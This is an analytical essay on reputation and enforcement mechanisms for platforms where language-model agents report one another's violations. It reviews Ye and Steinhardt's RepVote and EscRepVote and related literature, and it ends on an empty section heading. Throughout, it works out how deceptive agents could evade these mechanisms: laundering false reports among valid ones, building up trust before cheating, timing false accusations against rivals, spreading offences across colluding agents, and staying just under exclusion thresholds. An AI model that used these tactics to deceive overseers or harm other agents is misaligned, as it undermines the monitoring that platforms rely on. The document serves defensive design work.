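This has an obvious weak spot. Suppose there are four peers. A gives all its trust to B, and B gives 80% to A and 20% to X, which once sent it a good file. X and its accomplice Y trust only each other. Each time the formula runs, a little standing leaks from B to X and none comes back, until X and Y hold all of it. EigenTrust deals with this by naming some peers as trustworthy in advance and returning a fixed share of all standing to them:

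t_j = (1 − e) × (sum over all i of c_ij × t_i) + e × p_j,

where p_j is j's portion of the returned share. If e is 0.2 and A and B are the pre-trusted peers, they end up with 70% of the standing and the colluding pair with 30%. That's much better, but it depends on the operator knowing whom to trust beforehand.

EigenTrust also assumes that a peer that supplies good files gives honest ratings, but this can fail. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated fishery, the finetuned agents overfished but reported each other accurately, so a platform that weighted reports by general conduct would have discounted good evidence. TRAVOS, described in *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020), is closer to RepVote because it discounts a witness's new opinions more when its past ones have been less accurate.

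Without a verifier, a platform might judge raters by whether they agree with everybody else. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes such a filter for the beta reputation system. The filter computes a seller's score from all buyers' ratings, discards buyers whose own ratings are too far from that score, and repeats until it has no more buyers to discard. If most buyers are dishonest, it discards the honest ones. If the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had vouched for each other, a majority rule would have marked the other 500 on the message board as unreliable. RepVote avoids this problem because a reporter's score depends on the verifier's verdicts, not on other agents' opinions.

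### What forgetting does

As Qi and colleagues argue, their moving average lets agents recover from past errors while still penalizing agents that consistently perform poorly. However, an agent that plans to offend again can recover the same way.

The table shows an agent's score for its reports under three methods. The agent files three false reports, then six valid ones, then another false one. The score starts at 2/3 under all three methods, and λ is 0.7 where it applies.

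| Method | After 3 false | After 3 valid | After 6 valid | After 1 more false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full count, as in RepVote | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Counts with forgetting | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Moving average | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

One explanation for the first nine reports is that the owner replaced a faulty model after the third. In that case, forgetting the early reports is right, because they came from a model that no longer runs. Under the full count, the new model must file six valid reports to regain the starting score, while under the other methods it must file only three.

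The other explanation is that the agent wanted a rival gone, failed three times, and filed accurate reports until its next accusation would carry weight again. Its tenth report then accuses the same rival. Before that report the two records are identical, so no formula that uses only the record can tell the two agents apart. With λ at 0.7, four valid reports are enough to get back above 2/3 no matter how many false ones came before, so an agent loses less by filing its false reports in bursts. If the platform fades the counts every round rather than with every report, an agent can stay quiet instead of filing accurate reports.

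One partial answer is to forget good acts faster than bad ones. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* uses two forgetting factors and applies the smaller one to good behaviour. With factors of 0.7 for valid reports and 0.9 for false ones, the agent in the table would need six valid reports, the same as with the full count, whether or not it had reformed.

Forgetting has the advantage of quickly catching an agent whose behavior gets worse. Under the full count, an agent with 60 valid reports drops below a score of 2/3 only on its 31st false report. With λ at 0.7, it drops below 2/3 on its second false report under either of the other methods. But long memory protects a platform from agents that reoffend after a short pause, so no single value of λ works well against both these agents and those that turn bad after a long good record.

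### Errors in the record

The score depends on the verifier's verdicts, so it really estimates how often the verifier agrees with an agent. Let t be the share of an agent's reports that are accurate, m the share of real violations that the verifier misses, and e now the share of false reports that it upholds. As the record grows, the score approaches

t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × e.

If an honest agent is right 95% of the time, and the verifier misses 35% of violations and upholds 5% of false reports, the agent's score settles at 0.62, below the threshold. With the same verifier, an agent that is right only 20% of the time settles at 0.17. The score still separates the two agents, but the platform no longer acts on the honest agent's reports unless another agent backs them up, assuming its separate reports aren't added together.

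A miss rate of 35% is a guess, though perhaps a plausible one, since the judge in these experiments, a far larger model than the runtime verifier, missed between a fifth and a quarter of the agents that gpt-5.4 flagged. Ye and Steinhardt report agreement figures only for the judge, not for the verifier. They acknowledge that their analysis of the scores also leaves out verifier noise.

More data only narrows the distribution around the wrong number. The errors are also unlikely to be random, since a small model will probably miss subtle violations more often than blatant ones. An agent that is good at spotting subtle deception could therefore score worse than one that reports only obvious cases.

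### Reliability that varies by task

A single score also hides variation in an agent's reliability. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, point out that a language-model agent's reliability can vary substantially with the prompt, the context, the tools and the task. Suppose an agent has been right in 18 of 20 reports about deceptive claims and in 2 of 10 about discriminatory advertising. Its overall score is 22/33, or 0.67, which is too low for the first kind of report and too high for the second. Separate scores would be 0.87 and 0.31.

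Qi and colleagues keep a separate moving average for each skill, alongside the overall score, and update only the skills that a task required. A platform could do the same for each norm, but each score would then rest on less evidence. An agent that files 14 reports under nine norms averages fewer than two per norm, so most of its scores would barely differ from the prior. A sensible compromise would be to use the agent's overall score as the prior for each norm, so that the scores diverge only as evidence accumulates.

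### Building up a score and then cheating

An agent can also build up a good score by behaving well while little is at stake, then cheat when there is a lot to gain. Researchers on reputation systems have long known about such attacks. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* lists strategic oscillation, in which an agent alternates between good and bad behaviour, among the three weaknesses that an earlier system called TrustGuard was designed to address.

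The formulas above encourage this because they count every act equally. Suppose an agent files 20 accurate reports about minor violations by agents with hardly any votes, then one false report against the most popular agent on the platform. Its score drops only from 0.96 to 0.92. RepVote limits what the agent gains, since a high score doesn't make the verifier more likely to uphold a report, but a high score does give the agent more attempts. A newcomer that can't add up its own reports gets one check before it falls below the threshold, while this agent gets 11. With the 5% error rate, the extra checks raise its chance of removing an honest rival from 5% to 43%.

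A platform could weight each report by what the reporter stood to gain from it. If the false report against the popular agent counted ten times as much as one against a minor agent, the score would fall to 2/3 at once. Ye and Steinhardt suggest a similar approach for future work, in which a report against a direct rival would affect the score or the decision to verify differently from a report against a distant agent. However, it is difficult to know who the rivals are and how much each would gain from a removal.

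Kumal and colleagues simulated a platform that gives tasks to 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, which work normally until round 30. From then on, one corrupts all of its outputs, another 70% and the third 60%. The platform permanently excludes an agent when its average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. It excluded the three malicious agents after 2, 11 and 20 rounds respectively, and it excluded no honest agents.

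This is a weaker test of build-up attacks than it appears, because the agent that corrupted everything apparently had no accumulated trust to exploit. Its reputation was 0.50 when the attack began, the same value that agents started with in the companion experiment. The exclusion rule also ignores the reputation score and uses a short window of recent tasks. In a separate set of simulations, lengthening the window from three tasks to 20 raised the average detection time from 6.1 rounds to 48, because old good behaviour kept the window's average down.

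An agent that knows the rule could probably avoid exclusion. By the published weights, a corrupted output from one of these agents scores about 0.8 if it arrives on time. If the agent corrupts three of every five outputs, evenly spaced, its average is about 0.5 and never reaches the 0.65 threshold. Its reputation would still suffer and it would get fewer tasks, but the platform would not exclude it. Kumal and colleagues say they did not test attackers that know the threshold and mix good and bad work to stay under it. Ye and Steinhardt penalize each further false report more heavily than the last because agents can mix true and false reports in the same way, a tactic known as reputation laundering.

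## Making each further offence cost more

Under RepVote, an agent that files two valid reports for every false one keeps its reliability score for reports at about 2/3, the level at which a single report from it starts a check. It can go on accusing honest rivals for as long as it finds enough guilty agents to report in between. (Ye and Steinhardt illustrate laundering with the opposite ratio, one valid report for every two false ones. That agent's score settles at 1/3, so its reports no longer start a check on their own.)

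EscRepVote keeps RepVote's procedure and changes only the weight of false reports in the score, which becomes

score = (a + v) / (a + b + v + φ).

Here v is the number of valid reports, a and b are the prior's 2 and 1, and φ is the total score penalty for f false reports. Ye and Steinhardt analyse three versions of φ:

- The symmetric penalty is φ = f. Each false report counts as much as a valid one, as in RepVote.
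- The asymmetric penalty is φ = k × f. Each false report counts k times as much as a valid one.
- The escalating penalty is φ = k × f × (f + 1) / 2. The first false report costs k, the second 2k, the third 3k, and so on. EscRepVote uses this one, with k = 3.

A newcomer's first false report lowers its score from 2/3 to 1/2 under the symmetric penalty and to 1/3 under the other two. Recovering from a first mistake is therefore much harder in EscRepVote than in RepVote.

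To see how much harder, set the score at or above its starting value, a / (a + b), and multiply out. Most terms cancel, leaving

b × v ≥ a × φ,

or v ≥ 2φ with the default prior. The table gives the number of valid reports an agent needs to be back at 2/3.

| False reports so far | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
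| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

### Where the score settles

Suppose an agent files n reports and lies in a constant share p of them. Then f is about p × n and v is about (1 − p) × n. As n grows, the effect of the prior shrinks toward zero.

Under the symmetric penalty the denominator is simply n, so the score approaches 1 − p. Under the asymmetric penalty the denominator is (1 − p) × n + k × p × n, and the score approaches

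(1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1) × p).

An agent that lies half the time ends up at 0.50 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

With escalation, φ is about k × p² × n² / 2. The score's numerator grows in proportion to n and its denominator in proportion to n², so the score approaches 0 for any p above zero. This holds even for an agent that lies once in a hundred reports, although its score takes much longer to fall.

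These limits determine how often an agent can lie indefinitely without its score dropping below 2/3. The agent can sustain any lying rate below 1/3 under the symmetric penalty and any rate below 1/7 under the asymmetric penalty, but no rate above zero under the escalating penalty. Raising k shrinks the range for the asymmetric penalty but never eliminates it, because each further lie carries the same penalty as the last and a fixed number of valid reports will always offset it.

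Under the asymmetric penalty, the more an agent lies, the lower its score levels off. An agent that lies in a tenth of its reports levels off at 0.75, and one that lies in half levels off at 0.25. Ye and Steinhardt also object that once the score levels off, it no longer separates agents by how much they abuse the mechanism, but this seems wrong. The escalating penalty, by contrast, sends every liar to the same limit. The better argument for escalation is that under the asymmetric penalty, an agent that lies in a tenth of its reports keeps its full influence however long it goes on lying.

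### How many lies fit into 300 reports?

An adversary needn't lie at a constant rate. It can keep count and file a false report whenever its score allows. Suppose it files N reports in total and wants as many of them as possible to be false, while its score never drops below 2/3. It needs 2φ valid reports to cover f false ones, so the two together must fit into N:

f + 2φ ≤ N.

With N = 300 and k = 3, this gives

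- symmetric: 3f ≤ 300, so at most 100 false reports
- asymmetric: 7f ≤ 300, so at most 42
- escalating: f + 3f × (f + 1) ≤ 300, so at most 9 (nine false reports use up 279, and ten would need 340).

The safest order is to file all the valid reports before any false ones. An agent with 270 valid reports has a score of 0.996, and nine false reports then lower it to exactly 2/3.

For large N, Ye and Steinhardt give the three budgets as N/3, N/7 and √(N/3). (For other parameters they are N × b / (a + b), N × b / (a × k + b) and √(2 × b × N / (a × k)).) So escalation doesn't abolish laundering, because a patient adversary can always tell one more lie, but it needs 60 further valid reports to offset the tenth and 120 to offset the twentieth.

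If the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of false reports, 100 false reports would get about five honest agents banned, 42 would get about two banned, and nine would probably get nobody banned. But no agent files 300 reports in a 15-round simulation. With 15 reports, the budgets for false reports are five, two and one, and with 20, the asymmetric and escalating penalties both allow two. Most of escalation's theoretical advantage over a plain asymmetric penalty would appear only in simulations much longer than the experiments, which don't test the asymmetric penalty on its own.

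Laundering also requires enough violators to report, and there may not be enough. The platform removes each violator it convicts, so an agent can get credit for reporting that violator only once, and even the largest simulations have only 32 bad agents. If only the bad agents break the norms, one of them could make at most 31 valid reports. Those would offset 15 false reports under the symmetric penalty, five under the asymmetric penalty and two under the escalating one. An honest agent that has made three mistakes faces the same shortage, because it needs 36 valid reports to regain its starting score and there are at most 32 bad agents to report.

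### The price for honest reporters

The escalating penalty depends on the number of false reports an agent has filed, and less and less on the share of its reports that are false. This is a problem for agents that report a lot. For example, suppose two honest agents are each wrong 5% of the time. One has filed 20 reports, one of them false, and has a score of 0.84. The other has filed 400, 20 of them false, and has a score of 0.38. The second agent has been more useful to the platform and is just as accurate, but a report from it is no longer enough to start a check.

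Ye and Steinhardt don't calculate how long an honest agent lasts, but the answer follows from their inequality. Let e now be the share of an honest agent's reports that the verifier rejects. After n reports, f = e × n and v = (1 − e) × n, and the condition v ≥ 3f × (f + 1) becomes

n ≤ (1 − 4e) / (3e²).

The reliability score of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time falls below 2/3 after about 3,200 reports. At a 5% error rate this takes about 107 reports, and at 10% it takes 20. An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time has no allowance. Runs of 15 rounds are probably too short to show this decline, except perhaps for the least accurate reporters.

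These are averages, and an early mistake can take an agent below the threshold much sooner. Under EscRepVote, this happens if any of the agent's first six reports is false. With a 5% error rate, the chance of that is 26%, compared with 10% under RepVote, where only the first two reports carry this risk. Under either system, the agent may then struggle to get its reports checked and so to recover.

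The value of e includes the verifier's mistakes. In the earlier example, an honest agent was right 95% of the time, but the verifier missed 35% of violations and rejected 38% of the agent's reports. After nine accepted reports and six rejected ones, that agent would have a score of 0.61 under RepVote and 0.15 under EscRepVote.

Designers of reputation systems have met this problem before. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback* describes a mechanism in which a buyer earns a reputation for honest feedback on sellers, and a single mistaken report is enough to ruin that reputation. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) reduces this risk by asking for feedback less often, since the buyer doesn't have to report if the seller admits that quality was low.

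### Forgiving old mistakes

A platform could let false reports fade from the record. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) shows little agreement on this among designers of networks whose nodes rate each other's general conduct. A system called CORE gives past behaviour more weight than current behaviour, so that a few wrong observations can't do much harm. CONFIDANT gives current behaviour more weight, so that a node can't rely on its past good conduct and a wrongly excluded node has a way to return. OCEAN lets bad ratings expire after a set time, while Pathrater gives excluded nodes no way to return.

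*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) also uses the compromise described earlier, forgetting bad acts more slowly than good ones. It still lets bad acts fade because a bad connection can make a good peer send corrupted data, which is the same sort of accident as an honest false report.

Slow fading also delays recovery for nodes that have really reformed. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) tested it against an attacker that alternates between good and bad behaviour. With an ordinary moving average, the attacker's score recovered quickly in every good phase. An asymmetric average, which gives a node's low past scores more weight than its current good behaviour, kept the score low. The score rose only very slowly, even when the node behaved well for 200 time slots in a row.

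Fading also undoes part of what escalation achieves. Suppose EscRepVote applied a forgetting factor of 0.95 to both counts, which caps their total at 20. An honest agent wrong 5% of the time would average one false report and 19 valid ones on its record, and it needs only six valid ones to keep its score above 2/3. Its score would fall below that only when its mistakes came close together. But an adversary could file one false report in every 14 indefinitely without its score dropping below 2/3. In 3,000 reports it could file more than 200 false ones, compared with 30 if nothing faded. The number of false reports it can file would again grow in proportion to its total reports, which escalation was meant to prevent.

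### Appeals

A platform could review the old mistakes an agent disputes instead of forgiving all of them. Ye and Steinhardt suggest, as future work, a first verifier that is cheap to run, followed by an expensive arbiter. The arbiter could hear appeals from reporters and take cases the first verifier marks as uncertain, which currently count as false reports.

Each successful appeal helps an agent a lot under an escalating penalty. Removing one of five false reports from the record saves the agent from having to file 30 valid ones. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and appeals reversed four in ten of its rejections, its rejection rate would drop to 6%, and it would last about 70 reports instead of 20.

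Large platforms reverse roughly four in ten of the moderation decisions that people appeal, according to *DSA appeals*, a blog's tally of the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* cites European figures showing that platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the law's first two years. These appeals concern people's posts and accounts, and people presumably appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the four-in-ten rate is a poor measure of how often a verifier errs overall. It does suggest that a first decision made at scale is often worth checking.

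A lying agent can appeal too, and every appeal uses the expensive arbiter. Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* explains that the Digital Services Act's suspensions for misuse apply to appeals as well as reports. *DSA appeals* counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded appeals, nearly all of them at YouTube, and only 438 for unfounded reports. So a platform that adds appeals probably needs a separate reliability score for them.

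Nobody seems to have tested much of this with language-model agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Under the protocol, disputes go first to a vote and then to arbitration, and misconduct leads to graduated sanctions. The paper's simulation covered the voting but not the arbitration or the sanctions.

### Punishing only what accidents can't explain

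Another approach is to assume that honest agents make mistakes at a known rate and act only against agents whose record is clearly worse. *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) works this out for taxpayers who fail to declare part of their income, when the authorities can see the omission but can't tell evasion from forgetfulness.

If the authorities meet each taxpayer only once, they can either punish every omission, which hurts honest people, or punish none, which invites evasion. Similarly, Backfire punishes every failed report, while Checked punishes none.

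With repeated encounters, Rubinstein shows that a policy based on the record does better. Let e be the rate of accidental offences. After n past occasions, the authorities punish a new offence only if the share of past occasions with an offence exceeds e plus a margin of

√(2 × c × e × (1 − e) × ln ln n) / √n,

where c is any constant above 1. The margin comes from a theorem on how far the average of many random events can stray from its expected value. It is just wide enough that an honest person, over an endless series of occasions, is punished only a finite number of times. And it shrinks toward zero, so a person who cares about their long-run average can't gain by offending on purpose.

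Both properties matter. A fixed margin would let a person offend deliberately at half that rate forever and almost never face punishment. Without any margin, chance would repeatedly push an honest person's record above e, so the punishments would never stop.

The platform would apply the test to reports to decide when to stop acting on an agent's accusations. If e = 5%, c = 1.1 and the agent has filed 300 reports, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, so the platform tolerates a rejection rate of up to 7.5%, or 22 rejected reports. An honest agent averages 15 rejections and has about a 3% chance of being over the limit at that point.

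An adversary that makes honest mistakes at the same rate as everyone else can use the margin to tell about seven deliberate lies in 300 reports and 25 in 3,000, a share that shrinks toward zero as intended. But Rubinstein assumes that accidents happen to everybody at the same rate, and a reporter can have fewer by taking more care. An adversary that double-checks its genuine reports can also use the whole allowance for accidents, which brings its total to 22 lies in 300. The table compares the number of false reports allowed under each rule.

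| Rule | 20 reports | 300 reports | 3,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric penalty | 6 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Asymmetric penalty, k = 3 | 2 | 42 | 428 |
| Escalating penalty, k = 3 | 2 | 9 | 30 |
| Rubinstein's test, e = 5% | 2 | 22 | 175 |
| Honest agent wrong 5% of the time, on average | 1 | 15 | 150 |

At 300 reports, the escalating penalty allows fewer false reports than an honest agent files, and by 3,000 it allows only a fifth as many as the agent files. Any rule that keeps an honest agent in good standing must also allow a careful agent to lie 5% of the time, because their records look alike. The test looks like the better choice for platforms where agents report often and the verifier is mediocre. Escalation suits platforms where agents seldom report and make honest mistakes even less often.

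The test requires the platform to know e. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, estimate a similar rate from the data. They simulated a marketplace where language models write product listings and often invent features. The platform never learns which features are real and sees only complaints, some of them made by mistake by satisfied buyers. If near-honest sellers are the largest group, their complaint rates cluster at the low end, and the platform can use that cluster to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints. It then ignores complaints up to that rate plus a margin, and lowers the seller's reputation for any excess.

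Over five rounds, honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the margin. But the margin also lets some lies go unpunished. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 30% of misled ones complain, and the margin is half the rate of mistaken complaints, a seller can invent a tenth of the claims it adds without penalty. When the researchers told language models to exploit the margin, the models went far beyond it, inventing 47% to 77% of their added claims, and lost their reputations. However, none of the four models was a recent frontier model, and a more capable one might well stay within the margin.

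In this design, the penalty grows with the seller's reputation, so the same excess of complaints brings a top-rated seller a penalty about 4.6 times as large as that for a seller at the bottom. Yang and colleagues do this because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and complain about them less often. Unlike EscRepVote, which raises the penalty with earlier offences, this design lowers it as the offender's reputation falls. That helps against agents that build up a good reputation and then cheat, but does less to deter agents with no reputation left to lose.

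### Reviews at fixed intervals

Rubinstein's result requires agents to value the distant future as much as the present. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) relaxes this requirement. In its model, an employer can't see how hard a worker tries, only whether each period ends in success or failure. The employer reviews the record every R periods, and the worker passes if the number of successes is at least the number expected from proper effort, minus a margin B. After a failed review, the two stop cooperating for M periods and then start afresh.

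The margin grows faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. So as reviews get longer, an honest worker becomes less likely to fail through bad luck, and the slack per period shrinks. Radner proves that such a scheme can get arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome if both sides are patient enough.

A platform could review each agent after every 100 reports. With e = 5% and a margin of five, an agent passes with up to ten rejected reports, and an honest one fails about 1% of the time. The platform would ignore a failing agent's reports for a while and then clear that agent's record, so that old mistakes don't accumulate as they do in EscRepVote.

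The weakness is that an agent can pass or fail before the block ends. An agent with 90 valid reports has already passed and can lie in all the rest. One with 11 rejections after 30 reports has already failed, so it has no reason to be honest in the remaining 70. Radner notes both problems in his own scheme. For the second, he suggests a penalty phase that gets longer the further the worker falls short, so the penalty escalates but starts only once the worker has gone past the allowed margin.

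Keeping evidence secret until the review is unlikely, on its own, to do much about the timing problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compared schemes based on private evidence with schemes that respond to public signals. Under a technical condition on what the signals reveal, they found only "small" gains from privacy, meaning that the inefficiency of the two kinds of scheme is of the same order as agents become more patient.

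### What the proofs leave out

Ye and Steinhardt's proofs about EscRepVote follow a single agent, and most assume a constant share of lies. The proofs don't cover mistakes by the verifier, strategies that respond to the current score, or coordination between agents. Ye and Steinhardt call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. A rule must prevent steady laundering to withstand cleverer adversaries, but that may not be enough.

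The budget of nine false reports is slightly more robust than this list suggests, because it covers every order in which one agent could file its reports, including an order that tracks the score. Coordination is a bigger gap, because a penalty that rises with each offence gives adversaries a reason to spread their offences across several agents. If 42 agents each file six valid reports and one false one, 42 of their 294 reports are false, as many as under the asymmetric penalty, and no agent's score drops below 2/3. Escalation helps against groups of agents that have already lost their standing. Under EscRepVote, 16 agents with five false reports each and no valid ones are needed to start a check together, compared with three under RepVote.

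Mistakes by the verifier may matter most. Once it rejects more than a quarter of accurate reports, even an agent that never lies cannot keep its score above the threshold for long. The platform would then start a check only when a newcomer reported or several agents accused the same target, so violations that only one experienced agent had noticed would go unpunished.

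## How the mechanisms performed in simulation

Ye and Steinhardt ran all five mechanisms in their three environments with four kinds of bad agent, one finetuned and three prompted. They averaged eight runs for each of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent.

### Scoring a mechanism by its removals

After each round, the true positive rate is the share of all violators in the run that the platform has removed so far, and the false positive rate is the share of all compliant agents that it has removed. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a curve that starts at (0, 0) and climbs as the platform removes more agents. If the platform removed agents at random, the curve would, on average, follow the diagonal.

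The score is the area under the mechanism's curve divided by the area under the diagonal, both measured up to the false positive rate where the curve ends, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. Suppose a platform has 16 violators and 16 compliant agents. By round 5 it has removed eight violators and two compliant agents, and by round 15 it has removed 12 violators and four compliant agents. The curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.125, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), and the area under it is 0.109. The area under the diagonal is 0.031, so the score is 3.5.

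If the curve is a straight line, the score is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. EscRepVote scored 2.76 on the advertising platform with finetuned agents, so it was roughly 2.76 times as likely to remove a violator as a compliant agent. The judge model flagged 31% of a sample of 896 advertising agents as violators. With that share of violators, about 45 of every 100 agents removed would be compliant.

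The score measures how selective a mechanism is, but not how many violators it removes. If agents are removed at a constant ratio, a mechanism that removes 5% of violators and 1% of compliant agents scores 5, even though it leaves 95% of violators in place and so enforces very little. One that removes 80% of violators and 20% of compliant agents scores only 4.

An agent counts as a violator if the judge finds a clear violation in any round, so one deceptive advertisement in 15 rounds is enough. This labelling has some odd effects:

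- An advertising agent that posts honestly but lies about its rivals should count as compliant, so removing it counts as a mistake.
- An agent that the platform bans after round 2 has no chance to break a norm in round 9. It may go down as compliant even if it would have become a violator, which works against mechanisms that ban quickly.
- The judge misses violations. In the fishery sample, the stronger model gpt-5.4 considered 37% of the agents that the judge had cleared to be violators. In the chatbot sample it was 28%, and on social media 13%. Some removals that count as mistakes were probably correct, which should pull the scores toward 1.

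### Five mechanisms in 12 settings

The table shows six of the settings, along with each mechanism's lowest and average score over all 12.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, aggressiveness-only | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Chatbot, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
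| Chatbot, explicit abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, subtle abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Lowest of 12 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Average of 12 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Naive, which bans every reported agent, did worse than random removal in five settings. Ye and Steinhardt report that Checked, which adds verification, beat Naive in all 12 settings, though both scored 0.92 in the fishery with explicit abuse.

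EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third in the other, where it trailed RepVote by 0.01. Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend it to a designer who doesn't know what kind of adversary to expect. But Backfire won five settings outright to EscRepVote's four, and it has the higher average.

Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. In the chatbot contest with explicit abuse, EscRepVote ranks second but scores only about a quarter as much as Backfire. Backfire's worst result relative to the winner is 30% of the winner's score (0.72 against 2.39). A designer who mainly wants to avoid a mechanism that does more harm than good should still choose EscRepVote, since its lowest score is 1.77, but one who wants to avoid falling far short of the best mechanism has no strong reason to prefer it.

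EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 settings, by 0.21 to 1.00. If each were equally likely to win any setting and the settings were independent, EscRepVote would win ten or more about 2% of the time. That is decent evidence, though the settings aren't really independent because they share environments and models. Its one large loss was in the fishery with finetuned agents, where RepVote scored 7.65.

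### Why Backfire did both best and worst

Backfire is the same as Checked, except that it removes the reporter when the verifier rejects a report. Any difference between their scores is therefore due to that rule or to chance.

In the chatbot contest with explicit abuse, the rule raised the score from 1.36 to 6.83. The bad agents in this contest had instructions to use reports against their rivals, and the rule banned the author of every rejected report. An agent that files three false reports in one round, each with a 90% chance of rejection, will almost certainly be banned before the next. It then can't report compliant agents again. Once most violators have left, honest agents also have less to report and fewer chances to make a mistake. EscRepVote, by contrast, leaves false reporters on the platform.

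With finetuned agents in the same contest, the rule lowered the score from 1.89 to 0.72, so Backfire removed compliant agents faster than violators. Ye and Steinhardt point to honest agents' mistakes and verifier errors, which set a minimum false positive rate for Backfire. On the advertising platform with aggressiveness-only agents, Backfire ended with about the same true positive rate as EscRepVote but roughly twice the false positive rate.

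Ye and Steinhardt also argue that Backfire catches more violators when bad agents abuse reports more often, but this can't fully explain the results. They report that agents with abuse hints only approached the finetuned agents' rate of false reporting in the chatbot contest, yet Backfire scored 5.80 with subtle abuse and 0.72 with finetuned agents. Another difference is that the good agents in the prompted runs used the version of Qwen that reasons at length, and they may have filed fewer mistaken reports.

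EscRepVote scored higher than Backfire in all six settings where the bad agents' instructions didn't mention abusing enforcement, and lower in five of the six where they did. Backfire would suit a platform whose main problem is owners openly telling their agents to attack competitors, as long as honest agents rarely make mistakes.

### How large should the first penalty be?

The penalty factor k sets the size of the penalty for a first false report. It is normally 3 in EscRepVote, but Ye and Steinhardt also tried 1, 5 and 7. They dropped the explicit abuse prompt, leaving nine settings, and ran each four times instead of eight. The table shows four settings and the average of all nine.

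| Setting | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.97 | 3.40 | 2.83 | 2.03 |
| Social media, aggressiveness-only | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 4.49 |
| Chatbot, aggressiveness-only | 4.43 | 3.13 | 6.61 | 3.64 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 4.38 | 4.47 | 8.93 | 5.33 |
| Average of nine | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

k = 3 was best in six of the nine settings, but k = 5 has the highest average, thanks to two very high scores. In the chatbot contest with aggressiveness-only agents, the score falls, doubles and falls again as k rises, and it is hard to think of a reason why it should. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the isolated peaks to variation between runs.

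Ye and Steinhardt's own figures show how large that variation is. The k = 3 column tests the same mechanism in the same settings as the main comparison, with fewer runs. On social media with finetuned agents, the mechanism scored 3.40 over four runs in the k = 3 column and 2.76 over eight in the main comparison. In the chatbot contest with aggressiveness-only agents, it scored 3.13 and 3.93, respectively. Many of the gaps between mechanisms in the main comparison are smaller than these differences, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages.

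The fishery is especially prone to such swings because it never has more than 20 agents. Suppose there are ten violators and ten compliant agents, and the platform removes eight of the violators. If it also removes one compliant agent, the true positive rate is eight times the false positive rate, but if it removes two, the ratio drops to four. A single mistaken verdict can halve the score, and this alone may explain RepVote's 7.65. If EscRepVote had lost in the fishery because it punishes honest mistakes too harshly, k = 5 should have done even worse, but it scored 8.93.

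This experiment does not establish Ye and Steinhardt's conclusion that k must be above 1. They base it on the fact that k = 1 was never best, but if all four values were equally good, k = 1 would still have about an 8% chance of never coming first. It also came second in five of the nine settings. The evidence for k = 3 is somewhat stronger, because if the values were equally good, there would be about a 4% chance of any one of them winning six or more settings.

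### Does escalation itself help?

EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 out of 12 comparisons, which is evidence that asymmetry and escalation help when combined. Ye and Steinhardt did not simulate a penalty that is asymmetric but doesn't escalate, so the results don't show how much each feature contributes.

The experiment on k is a partial substitute. With k = 1, the first false report carries the same penalty as in RepVote, the second a penalty of 2 and the third a penalty of 3, so escalation is the only difference. (Ye and Steinhardt's appendix describes k = 1 as a symmetric rule, but the penalty in their formula still escalates.) EscRepVote with k = 1 scored higher than RepVote in six of the nine settings. If the two mechanisms were equally good, a result at least this favourable to escalation would occur about a quarter of the time. The comparison also mixes results from four runs with results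 from eight.

Even a direct test of the escalating penalty against the asymmetric one would probably have shown little difference in 15 rounds. An agent with two false reports and no valid ones has a score of 0.22 under the asymmetric penalty and 0.17 under the escalating one. Both are far below the 2/3 that starts a check, so the platform would treat the agent differently under the two penalties only when several discredited agents accused the same target. Three such agents would start a check under the asymmetric penalty, while the escalating one would require four. The argument for escalation over plain asymmetry therefore rests on the proofs.

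### Removing violators or changing their behaviour

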